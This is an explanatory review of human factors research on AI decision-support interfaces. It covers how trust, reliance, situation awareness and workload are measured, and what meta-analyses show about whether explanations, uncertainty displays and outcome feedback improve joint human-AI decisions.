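# How the design of AI interfaces affects trust, situation awareness and acceptance at work

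## Trust, reliance, awareness and workload, and how they are measured

People at work use artificial intelligence (AI) and automation through an interface. A radiologist sees a mark on a scan, a ship's officer sees a proposed course, and an office worker sees a drafted reply with a send button. Research on how these interfaces affect users comes mainly from human factors, the discipline that fits equipment and tasks to human abilities, and from the study of human–computer interaction. Much of it began with cockpits, control rooms and ships' bridges, where engineers had automated parts of the job long before machine learning, and it now extends to medicine, security and desk work. This research commonly measures four things, namely how far people trust a system, how far they rely on it, how well they understand the situation around them, and how much mental effort the work requires. A change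 to the interface can improve one of these and worsen another, so it matters which of them a study measured.

An emergency doctor might suspect that a patient with a fever and a fast pulse has a viral infection that needs only observation, while a decision-support tool recommends immediate treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Beside the recommendation, the tool shows the figure 82% and the three readings that most influenced the result. The figure is a confidence display, meaning the system's estimate of how likely its output is to be right in this case, shown as a number, word or graphic. The readings are an explanation, meaning information about why the system produced the output. The interface would be more transparent if it also showed what data the tool was receiving, how it was processing them and what it forecast for the next few hours. Designers grade transparency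 in levels.

Trust is the doctor's attitude toward the tool, while reliance is what the doctor does with its recommendation, whether that is following, changing or ignoring it. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, such as when the doctor sends a patient with sepsis back to the waiting room despite the tool's advice. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, such as when the doctor starts sepsis treatment because of the tool but the patient has a virus. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, can lead to over-reliance, but a doctor who checks carefully may also accept a mistake.

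Situation awareness is the doctor's understanding of what is happening to the patient and where it is heading. Workload is the mental effort the decision demands. A handover is the passing of a task between the tool and the doctor, in either direction. For example, the tool might order blood tests by itself and pass the case to the doctor once a result falls outside its range. A parallel workflow is a second set of steps beside the existing routine, such as logging in to a separate screen and typing the readings again. Acceptance covers both whether the doctor is willing to use the tool and whether they still use it a year later, and researchers have built separate models for it. A doctor may speak well of a tool but never open it, or use it daily because the hospital insists.

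### Trust as an attitude, reliance as an act

A widely used definition, from Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, describes trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach their goals in a situation that is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. Earlier authors had used the word for an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, and even the state of being at risk. Lee and See distinguished these meanings using a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so trust does not always lead to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence, workload and situation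 awareness also affect whether the operator relies on it.

People can rely on automation too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called these failures misuse and disuse, terms that much of the field still uses. Misuse is over-reliance, which shows up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, and false alarms are a common cause. They also used the term abuse for cases where designers and managers automate a function without considering how this affects the performance of the people who operate it. Lee and See give examples of both misuse and disuse. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running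 aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

High or low trust is a problem only when it doesn't match what the system can do. Lee and See call this match calibration. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. They also describe resolution, which is how precisely trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, users' trust barely changes even if a system goes from excellent to mediocre. Trust can also be specific or unspecific. For example, our doctor might sensibly trust the sepsis tool with adults and distrust it with infants, while a colleague trusts it equally for all patients.

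Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked people to rate four statements on a seven-point scale, among them "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy." The answers agreed closely with one another (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of such agreement, was 0.89), so the four statements probably measure a single attitude. Alpha is a fair test of a questionnaire's consistency, but it doesn't show whether the attitude predicts what people do. The participants also gave their ratings only once, after 16 decisions in which they could rely on the AI or not.

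### Situation awareness: asking the operator, or testing

Most work on situation awareness starts from the three-level model that the engineer Mica Endsley published in 1995. At level 1, perception, a doctor notices that a patient's pulse is fast and blood pressure is falling. At level 2, comprehension, the doctor understands that these signs together point to failing circulation. At level 3, projection, the doctor foresees that the patient may be in shock within hours. A display can support one level and neglect the next. A red number draws attention to a reading without showing what it means, and a finished diagnosis can let the doctor skip putting the readings together. Awareness is also separate from the decision that follows, since someone who understands a situation perfectly may still choose badly, for instance because of poor training.

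The best-known test of awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). While an operator works in a simulator, the experimenter freezes the simulation at unpredictable moments, blanks the screens and asks questions whose answers can be checked against the simulator's data. An air traffic controller might have to say which aircraft are in the sector, which two are on conflicting paths, and which will leave the sector next. The score is the share of correct answers, and the experimenter can break it down by level of awareness. Before the test, someone must work out what the operator needs to know. The method also needs a simulation, because an experimenter cannot blank the monitors of, for example, a working emergency department. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* that this need for a simulation limits the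 method's use in real settings.

A related technique, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), leaves the displays on. The experimenter asks questions during the task and times the answers, assuming that a person with good awareness either knows the answer or knows where to look. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared these methods across 243 studies. Sensitivity, the ability of a measure to register differences between conditions, was 94% for SAGAT, 73% for other real-time probes and 64% for SPAM. Endsley has a stake in this result, since Salmon, in *Situation awareness measurement*, credits SAGAT to Endsley's 1995 work.

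The cheap alternative is to ask people how aware they were. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which dates from 1990, operators rate themselves after the task on three broad dimensions: how much the situation demanded of their attention, how much attention they had to supply, and how well they understood what was happening. The usual score is

SA = understanding − (demand − supply)

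Two of the three terms in the SART score are about attention, so the score is already close to a measure of workload. More seriously, people who missed something do not know that they missed it, so they cannot lower their rating for it. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews covering at least 477 studies, found that most comparisons of SART with question-based tests showed no significant correlation. Self-ratings seem to follow people's confidence and workload, and those who did well on the task tend to think that they understood it. The review recommends SAGAT as the current best practice but notes that it is awkward to use. When a study reports that a new display "improved situation awareness", the reader therefore has to find out whether it tested people's awareness or only asked them to rate it.

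Sensors might one day measure situation awareness without interrupting anyone. Shen (2026), in *Multimodal approach to situation awareness classification using physiological sensors*, used data from 31 people performing a computer task that imitates several of a pilot's duties at once. Periodic freezes in the task provided the true awareness scores, and statistical models predicted from bodily signals alone whether awareness was high or low. The models did better than guessing, with recordings of the brain's electrical activity contributing most and eye-tracking next. For Level 3 awareness, however, they did not significantly outperform a rule that gave the same answer every time. Level 3 is the ability to foresee what comes next, which is arguably what a supervisor of automation needs most.

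*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) of 87 studies from 2000 to 2024 with 265 effect sizes, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. This is about what one would expect if awareness is one of several things that contribute to good work. An experiment that shows an increase in awareness therefore still needs to measure performance. Part of the older evidence for a stronger link deserves caution, because some pooled estimates left out effects that were not statistically significant, which pushes the average upwards.

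### Workload

The standard questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which the US space agency developed in the 1980s. After a task, people rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, how well they think they performed, effort and frustration. In the full version they also go through all 15 pairs of these scales and pick, for each pair, the one that contributed more to the load. The number of times a scale wins, from zero to five, is its weight, and

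workload = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

Many researchers leave out the comparisons and take the plain average of the six ratings. Because the scales measure such different things, the total can fall for reasons that have little to do with thinking. An interface that annoys people less will score lower even if the decision is just as hard, so the separate scales are worth reporting. Researchers can also infer workload from behaviour, for example by giving the person a small second task and measuring how much worse they do on it, or from signals such as heart rate and pupil size.

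Workload and awareness affect each other. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, had people operate unmanned vehicles on an inspection task and found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload increased. But reducing workload does not always restore awareness. The easiest way for the doctor to reduce the night's workload is to accept every recommendation unread. Mental demand would drop and the questionnaire would record an improvement, but the doctor would know less about each patient. A lower workload score therefore shows an improvement only when combined with some measure of what people still notice and decide.

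### Counting good and bad reliance

Reliance is behaviour, so researchers can count how often it occurs. The two simplest measures are the share of decisions that match the AI's advice and the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found each measure in eight of them. Neither accounts for whether the advice was right, so someone who agrees with the AI 90% of the time may be assessing its advice well or accepting it without assessing it.

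Schemmer and colleagues point out that counting how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice doesn't show whether the advice influenced them. If a doctor had independently reached the same wrong diagnosis as the tool, the case would be counted as over-reliance even though the advice changed nothing. To separate influence from coincidence, researchers need to know what the person would have decided alone. In Schemmer and colleagues' procedure, the person therefore makes a decision, sees the advice, and then decides again. The first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible sequences. They discard the four in which the first decision and the advice agree, and build two ratios from the rest.

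Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI was right:

RAIR = cases in which the person switches to the right answer ÷ all cases with the person first wrong and the AI right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases in which the person was first right and the AI was wrong:

RSR = cases in which the person stays with the right answer ÷ all cases with the person first right and the AI wrong

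RAIR and RSR both range from 0 to 1. Under-reliance lowers RAIR, and over-reliance lowers RSR. Later experiments, such as *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), use both measures.

Either ratio can mislead on its own. A person who never changes an answer has a perfect RSR of 1 and an RAIR of 0, and a person who always gives way has the reverse. Someone who switches at random in 30% of disagreements has an RAIR of 0.3 and an RSR of 0.7. These add up to 1, as they do for any other rate of random switching. When there are two possible answers, the amount by which the sum exceeds 1 points to an ability to tell good advice from bad.

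The experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows why this matters. They asked 200 people recruited online to sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake, with advice from a model that was right 86% of the time in general. The researchers chose the 16 test reviews so that the advice was right on half of them. Without explanations, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR 71.9%. These add up to barely more than 100%, which means that participants switched to the AI's answer about as often when it was wrong (28% of disagreements) as when it was right (30%). Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice, but participants mostly kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong. In the group that also saw the words that had influenced the model, RAIR rose to 38.9% and RSR fell to 69.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. This group did distinguish right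 from wrong advice a little, though the rise in RAIR only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05).

A related question is whether the person adds anything to the AI. Call the number of cases in the AI-right group CA and the number in the AI-wrong group IA. Compared with an AI working alone, a person rescues RSR × IA decisions and spoils (1 − RAIR) × CA, so the pair beats the AI only if

RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA

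In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, the AI is wrong in 12 where the person was initially right (IA) and right in 20 where the person was initially wrong (CA). With an RSR of 0.75, the person keeps the right answer in nine of the 12. With an RAIR of 0.6, the person switches to the right answer in 12 of the 20 and stays wrong in eight. The pair therefore makes one more correct decision than the AI alone, nine gained minus eight lost. The pair beats the person alone if RAIR × CA exceeds (1 − RSR) × IA, which here is 12 against 3. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the label "appropriate reliance" for results that beat both the person and the AI. Their participants did not meet this standard, since with explanations they reached 56.3% accuracy, which was not significantly better than people managed unaided.

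The two-step procedure changes the task, because people who have already committed to an answer may cling to it. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this is one reason why RAIR was so low. The procedure also differs from ordinary work, where few doctors write down a diagnosis before opening the tool.

### When accuracy rises and people accept more wrong advice

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, offers a way to analyse reliance without a first decision. Treat the acceptance of right advice as a hit and the acceptance of wrong advice as a false alarm. H is the share of right recommendations that the person accepts and F the share of wrong recommendations that the person accepts. The function z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. Two quantities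 follow:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first, d′, is the ability to discriminate. It is zero when someone accepts right and wrong advice equally often. The second, c, is the general leaning: below zero the person tends to accept, above zero to reject. (If H or F is exactly 0 or 1, z is infinite, and analysts apply a small correction.)

A hypothetical example shows what the two add to plain accuracy. A system makes 100 recommendations on yes-or-no questions, 80 of which are right. A user works first with one display, then with a new one.

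| | First display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, of 80 | 72 (H = 0.90) | 76 (H = 0.95) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, of 20 | 10 (F = 0.50) | 12 (F = 0.60) |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 82 | 84 |
| d′ | 1.28 | 1.39 |
| c | −0.64 | −0.95 |

Accuracy has gone up by two points, and the user accepts more wrong advice than before. Discrimination is slightly better, but most of the change is in c, because the user has become more willing to accept advice. That change alone would have been enough to produce the gain in accuracy. If d′ had stayed at 1.28 and acceptance of right advice had risen to 95%, the user would have accepted about 13 of the 20 wrong recommendations and still made about 83 correct decisions. When most advice is right, leaning towards acceptance raises accuracy. The value of c that maximises accuracy is ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′, where p is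 the share of right advice. This value is −1.08 for the user with the first display, whose actual c was higher, which means the user was too sceptical to maximise accuracy.

Whether the new display is an improvement depends on things outside the table. If the system were right only half the time and the user went on accepting at the same rates, correct decisions would fall from 70 in 100 to 67 or 68. The break-even point is a system that is right two thirds of the time. Costs matter just as much. The new display spares the user four wrongful rejections and adds two wrongful acceptances, so it does net harm wherever a wrongful acceptance costs more than twice as much as a wrongful rejection. An emergency department, an air defence unit and a spam filter will not agree on that ratio. (With only 20 wrong recommendations, a difference of two could also be luck, a common weakness of experiments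 in which the AI seldom errs.)

Real experiments show the same pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the effect of explanations on following the advice did not measurably depend on whether the advice was right. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a clearer trade-off. Explanations that included examples gave an RAIR between 0.3% and 32.9% higher than explanations that only listed influential features, and an RSR between 1.0% and 24.6% lower than no explanation. These intervals are wide, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but the two ratios moved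 in opposite directions, as they do when people become more willing to defer to the AI whether or not it is right.

### Why trust ratings cannot stand in for behaviour

Trust and reliance are related, but a trust questionnaire cannot replace counting how often people follow the AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said on a questionnaire that they were inclined to rely on the AI followed its recommendations more often. The correlation was .425, so the answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour (.425 squared).

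The larger problem is that the 18% reflects agreement with the AI, including agreement with its mistakes. In the hotel-review experiment, Schemmer and colleagues found that people with more trust had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, meaning they accepted more right advice and more wrong advice. Trust behaved like the leaning c in signal detection, with no sign of sharper judgement. A designer who raised trust and changed nothing else would expect people to accept more advice of both kinds, which helps or harms depending on how good the system is.

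Behaviour can also change when trust ratings do not. In the same experiment, RAIR differed by nine percentage points between the groups with and without explanations, but average trust was nearly the same, at 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7. With the questionnaire alone, the explanations would have appeared to have no effect.

People also act against their own attitudes. Citing earlier research, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system. Someone who generally trusts an adviser can also decide that it is wrong in a particular case. A lower trust rating might even accompany better habits. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the AI's explanations more reported being more inclined to rely on it, while those who used the underlying evidence more reported being less inclined to. This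 is a correlation, and sceptical people may simply look at evidence more. Still, an organisation that chose between two interfaces by their trust scores could discard the one that got people to check the evidence. Trust ratings are still useful for measuring attitudes, for example to find out why staff avoid a tool.

### How far the experiments reach

Research that measures reliance through behaviour is also young. Raees and Papangelis began with 729 search results from 2018 onwards and kept 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance, most of them from 2023 to 2025. These experiments defined appropriate reliance in three ways. Ten compared only the final decision with the advice, ten used the approach built on RAIR and RSR, and two classified the technology's influence on the person as beneficial or harmful. A person who was wrong, received wrong advice and stayed wrong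 counts as over-reliant in the first approach but is excluded from the second, so two papers can report different rates of over-reliance from identical behaviour.

Attempts to improve matters had mixed results, with seven positive, five negative and six without an explicit effect. Second opinions and cognitive forcing (interface steps that make people think before they accept advice) were among the methods with good results. Showing the AI's uncertainty and several common kinds of explanation were among those without an explicit effect. The tally is a rough guide at best, because it ignores the size of the effects and combines design choices with circumstances that interface designers don't control, such as the difficulty of the task.

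Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, mostly people from online labour platforms, and nearly half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Seven used a simulated AI. In the hotel-review study, participants earned an extra 12 cents for a correct decision. An experienced doctor knows far more than these participants, has more to lose and may be more stubborn, and it is hard to predict in which direction these differences would shift the results. Most of the experiments also cover a single session with fixed right answers, so they do not show how people rely on a tool after they have used it for a year and learned how it tends to behave. Generated text is a further problem for the formulas, because a drafted letter or a summary can be partly right and the user can keep half of it. There is then no clear switch from a wrong answer to a right one for RAIR to count.

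## What an explanation adds to a recommendation

A recommendation to treat a patient for sepsis can come with reasons in several forms, and the methods that produce them are called explainable AI (XAI). A simple model needs no such method because the doctor can see how it works, for example that it adds one point for a fast pulse and two for low blood pressure. A neural network is too complicated to read this way, so a second program estimates afterwards what drove the output. This explanation is an approximation and can be wrong even when the recommendation is right.

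### Four kinds of explanation

Feature attribution divides the output among the inputs. Suppose a tool puts the average patient's chance of sepsis at 12% and this patient's at 82%. The attribution accounts for the 70 points in between:

12 (average) + 30 (lactate) + 28 (blood pressure) + 20 (pulse) − 8 (white cell count) = 82

Lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, raised the figure most here, while a normal white cell count lowered it. SHAP, one of the most common explanation methods, produces sums of this kind, which the screen usually shows as bars. For a scan, the equivalent is a heat map over the image.

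An example-based explanation shows earlier cases that resemble the present one, such as four patients with similar readings who all turned out to have sepsis. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have produced a different output. For example, the tool would have recommended observation if the patient's lactate had been 1.8 instead of 3.6. Counterfactuals are probably the most useful kind of explanation for someone whose loan application was rejected, because they identify something the applicant could change. The doctor cannot change the lactate so easily, but does learn how close the case is to getting a different recommendation.

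A rule gives conditions that are enough to produce the output. For instance, the tool recommends treatment whenever lactate is above 3 and systolic blood pressure is below 95, whatever the other readings are. Researchers call this kind of rule an anchor.

All of these describe the model, but the doctor is asking about the patient. Lactate may have raised the figure by 30 points, and the patient may still have a virus.

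### Separating the explanation from the advice

To isolate the effect of an explanation, an experiment must compare people who receive advice with an explanation to people who receive the same advice without one. Comparing explained advice with no advice measures the combined effect of the advice and the explanation. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, made both comparisons in a meta-analysis of 33 experiments from 27 articles. In all of them people sorted cases into categories, and Haag measured the share of decisions they got right. The results are standardised differences, which are the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary.

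| Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, experiments with low risk of bias only | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, feature attribution only | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| The same, examples only | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| The same, counterfactuals only | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

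The comparison of explained advice with no support covers about 4,600 people, and the comparison with advice alone covers about 7,700. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person with explained advice would do better than a random person without support about 64% of the time, and better than a random person with advice alone about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the advice, not the explanation.

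Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated the experiments with a standard checklist from medical research, which covers, for example, how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they dropped participants afterwards. In the 17 experiments with a low risk of bias, the difference was 0.05, which could easily be due to chance. It was 0.11 where Haag had some concerns and 0.28 where the risk was high, so explanations seemed to help most in the weakest experiments. Without the four high-risk experiments, the overall difference falls to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15). In the comparison with no support, the benefit was, if anything, larger in the low-risk experiments than in the others (0.62 against 0.37).

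The interval for the low-risk experiments ends at 0.14, which makes a large average benefit unlikely, though these figures don't prove that explanations do nothing. The effect also seems to have been small in most of these experiments and different in a few. When Haag removed five outlying results, the average hardly changed, and the share of variation not explained by chance fell from 50% to 15%.

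The table doesn't show that designers should choose feature attribution over other kinds of explanation, although it is the only kind with a statistically significant benefit of its own. The intervals for examples and counterfactuals are so wide that each contains the whole interval for attribution, and a direct test found no significant difference between the kinds (p = 0.49). Rules have no estimate of their own because Haag counted anchors among the counterfactuals. Haag suspects that the fit between explanation and task matters more than the kind of explanation. A counterfactual may help someone who is exploring how a model behaves, yet slow down someone who has to sort cases quickly. Wording, length and medium may matter too.

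The meta-analysis has limits that matter for work outside the laboratory. It measures accuracy, so it would not show whether an explanation saved time or taught people something they could use later. Some of the groups with "advice alone" also saw a confidence score, which may have narrowed the gap.

Explanations also go with slightly higher trust. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 (0.174 to 0.218) between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it (the paper also gives the figure as 0.194). Explainability therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in their abstract and weak in their results, and weak is the usual term for values between 0.1 and 0.3. Results varied considerably between studies, as did the ways of measuring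 trust, with 60 studies using questionnaires and 30 using methods such as interviews and observation. A stronger correlation would not necessarily be better, because people with more trust in the hotel-review experiment also accepted more wrong advice.

### Why agreement rises more than discernment

An explanation can sharpen someone's judgement only if it looks different when the advice is wrong, and many explanations do not. Suppose the patient with the fast pulse and low blood pressure has a virus, and the tool wrongly recommends treatment for sepsis. The attribution will list pulse, blood pressure and lactate, much as it would for a patient who had sepsis. The doctor sees that the tool used sensible evidence and has one more reason to agree. Attribution is little help when reasonable evidence happens to mislead, but it can expose a mistake with an absurd cause, such as when the longest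 bar belongs to a loose sensor or to the time of day.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, point out that in many experiments the AI is more accurate than the participants. Agreeing with it more often can then raise participants' accuracy even if their judgement hasn't improved, so some of Haag's 0.09 could simply reflect greater deference.

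Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tried to trace how explanations lead people to defer. Their 200 participants, from an online platform, judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, both before and after seeing a model's advice. About half of them also saw which features of the car had pushed the model towards its answer. The model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to make half of the advice wrong. Participants got no feedback on their accuracy during the experiment.

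The researchers were mainly interested in harmful consultations, in which a person gives up a right answer for wrong advice. Participants averaged 1.0 of these and only 0.6 helpful ones, in which right advice corrects a wrong answer, so they would have done better without the AI. Those who found the AI more transparent had more consultations of both kinds, and the two associations were almost identical (0.173 for harmful and 0.174 for helpful). This looks like a general tendency to accept the AI's advice.

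For harmful consultations, people who saw the AI as more transparent made fewer harmful switches than others who trusted it equally and held it equally responsible for the outcome (−0.255). But people who saw the AI as more transparent also tended to think it more competent and to hold it more responsible. Greater trust in its competence added 0.211 to the association between perceived transparency and harmful switches, and the shift in responsibility added 0.217. Together these outweighed the reduction, so the overall association was positive.

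This account is plausible, but only its first step rests on random assignment. Participants rated transparency, trust and responsibility in a questionnaire after the last car, and those who had followed the AI throughout may have rated it highly because they had followed it. Explanations had a correlation of only 0.105 with harmful consultations, which could be due to chance in a sample of 200. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people who regard an AI as transparent than about the effect of adding an explanation.

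Wrong explanations can do harm even when the advice is right. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), an experiment with 160 people, wrong explanations attached to correct advice lowered the joint performance of people and AI. They also taught people faulty ways of doing the task, and this effect lasted after people stopped working with the AI. Such damage to learning matters especially for trainees, and counting right and wrong decisions would not reveal it. In *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), a study of 136 people, imperfect explanations affected both reliance and joint performance.

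### The cost of checking

Some researchers treat over-reliance as an unavoidable human weakness. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people decide, not always consciously, whether checking is worth the effort. Someone who receives advice can accept it, do the whole task alone, or use the explanation to check the advice. In a simplified form of their argument, checking is worthwhile if

p × B > C

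where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, B is what the person gains by catching a mistake, and C is the effort of checking. On this account an explanation reduces over-reliance by making C smaller. If following the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, C stays where it was and people go on accepting advice unchecked. Vasconcelos and colleagues think that this is why many earlier experiments found no benefit. In one of them, participants answered questions about a text, and reading the AI's written argument took about as much effort as reading the text.

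Five studies, with 731 people in total, used mazes to test the idea. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI recommended one, correctly in 80% of cases. The explanation was a coloured line from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake. The mazes came in three sizes, from 10 by 10 squares to 50 by 50.

The line made no difference to over-reliance in the small mazes, which fits the theory because people could solve those mazes at a glance. It reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, and accuracy rose. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in the medium mazes but did not find one. The theory predicts the direction of the effect, but not how hard a task must be before an explanation reduces over-reliance.

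Other studies in the series changed the remaining terms. When the explanation was a list of directions ("left, up, right") instead of a line, C went up, and people accepted more wrong advice. The list seemed no better than no explanation. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, C fell to almost nothing and over-reliance fell to 0%, though only 15 people saw this version. Raising B also reduced over-reliance. In a study of 114 people, over-reliance was lower with a bonus of 50 cents for each correct maze than with a bonus of one cent. If one recommendation in five is wrong, a successful check is worth 10 cents on average with the larger bonus and 0.2 cents with the smaller one, so it makes sense that people on the smaller bonus checked less. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to follow and on explanations for harder mazes.

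However, mazes are a favourable case, because a line that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right, and in these studies every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. Few explanations at work show so clearly whether an answer is right. A list of the readings that influenced the AI does not prove that a patient has sepsis, so a doctor who wants to check must still examine the patient. The closest equivalents are explanations that point directly to the evidence, for example by marking a spot on a scan or citing the contract sentence on which a summary depends. Even these help mainly with false alarms, because a radiologist can easily check what the AI marked but must still search the rest of the image for what it missed.

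Later experiments support this account only in part. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same premise, that people struggle to validate the output of an opaque model, and reports that explanations raise performance. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) describes two experiments in which a total of 474 people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected errors in a text. The AI's suggestions came with a full explanation, a partial one or none. The paper recommends partial explanations where over-reliance is especially dangerous, as in medical diagnosis. A theory based purely on effort does not easily explain this, since a partial explanation leaves the person more to do. Perhaps a complete explanation is so convenient that people accept it uncritically, while a gap makes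 them think. People who enjoy effortful thinking also gained more from explanations, whereas Vasconcelos and colleagues had found no clear sign of such a difference in their hardest mazes.

### When people find out whether the advice was right

An organisation that could also let the AI decide alone needs a stricter comparison than Haag's. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compared people working with an AI against whichever of the two did better alone. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

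People and AI together were more accurate than either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task, but less accurate than the AI alone when the AI was better. Both results appeared in one set of experiments that used the same design throughout. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

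Explanations made no detectable difference. People and AI together did worse than the better partner alone by 0.25 with explanations and by 0.21 without them, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers look elsewhere. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They found the same overall pattern across 420 papers. People and AI together did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better partner, by 0.35. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002). But this was one of many exploratory comparisons, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways. Explanations could also produce such a gain merely by persuading people to accept more of a strong AI's advice.

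Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 2024 data and reached a more hopeful conclusion. In the typical experiment, people worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and never learned which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with outcome feedback, in which participants saw the correct answer after each case. When people had explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), but the interval includes zero (−0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

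Explanations and feedback might work together because a doctor who regularly finds out which patients had sepsis can learn what the explanation tends to look like when the tool is wrong. Perhaps the bar for pulse is unusually long in those cases. Without feedback, the doctor can't learn this from the bars. The experiments described above fit this idea. Participants in the car-price experiment had no feedback, while those given mazes first practised with the AI and learned after each practice maze whether they had been right.

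Still, Berger and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. None of the 74 papers compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, so the studies that gave feedback may have had easier tasks, better AI or keener participants. When Berger and colleagues added the characteristics recorded in the original meta-analysis, one at a time, the direction of the effect held, but characteristics that weren't recorded could still explain it. The favourable figure also depends on only 24 results, against 148 for explanations without feedback. (This makes 172 results with explanations, where the 2024 paper counted 142.) An experiment that varied both feedback and explanations would answer the question far better than another reanalysis.

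Many workplaces would struggle to supply the feedback anyway. A bank often waits years to learn which borrowers repay, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. An emergency doctor may not hear what happened to a patient after handing them over to a ward.

### Explaining where the AI goes wrong

If people cannot discover an AI's weaknesses, designers can describe them. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, using a task in which the operator controls a constantly changing process. They found that explaining the weaknesses improved the joint performance of the operator and the AI.

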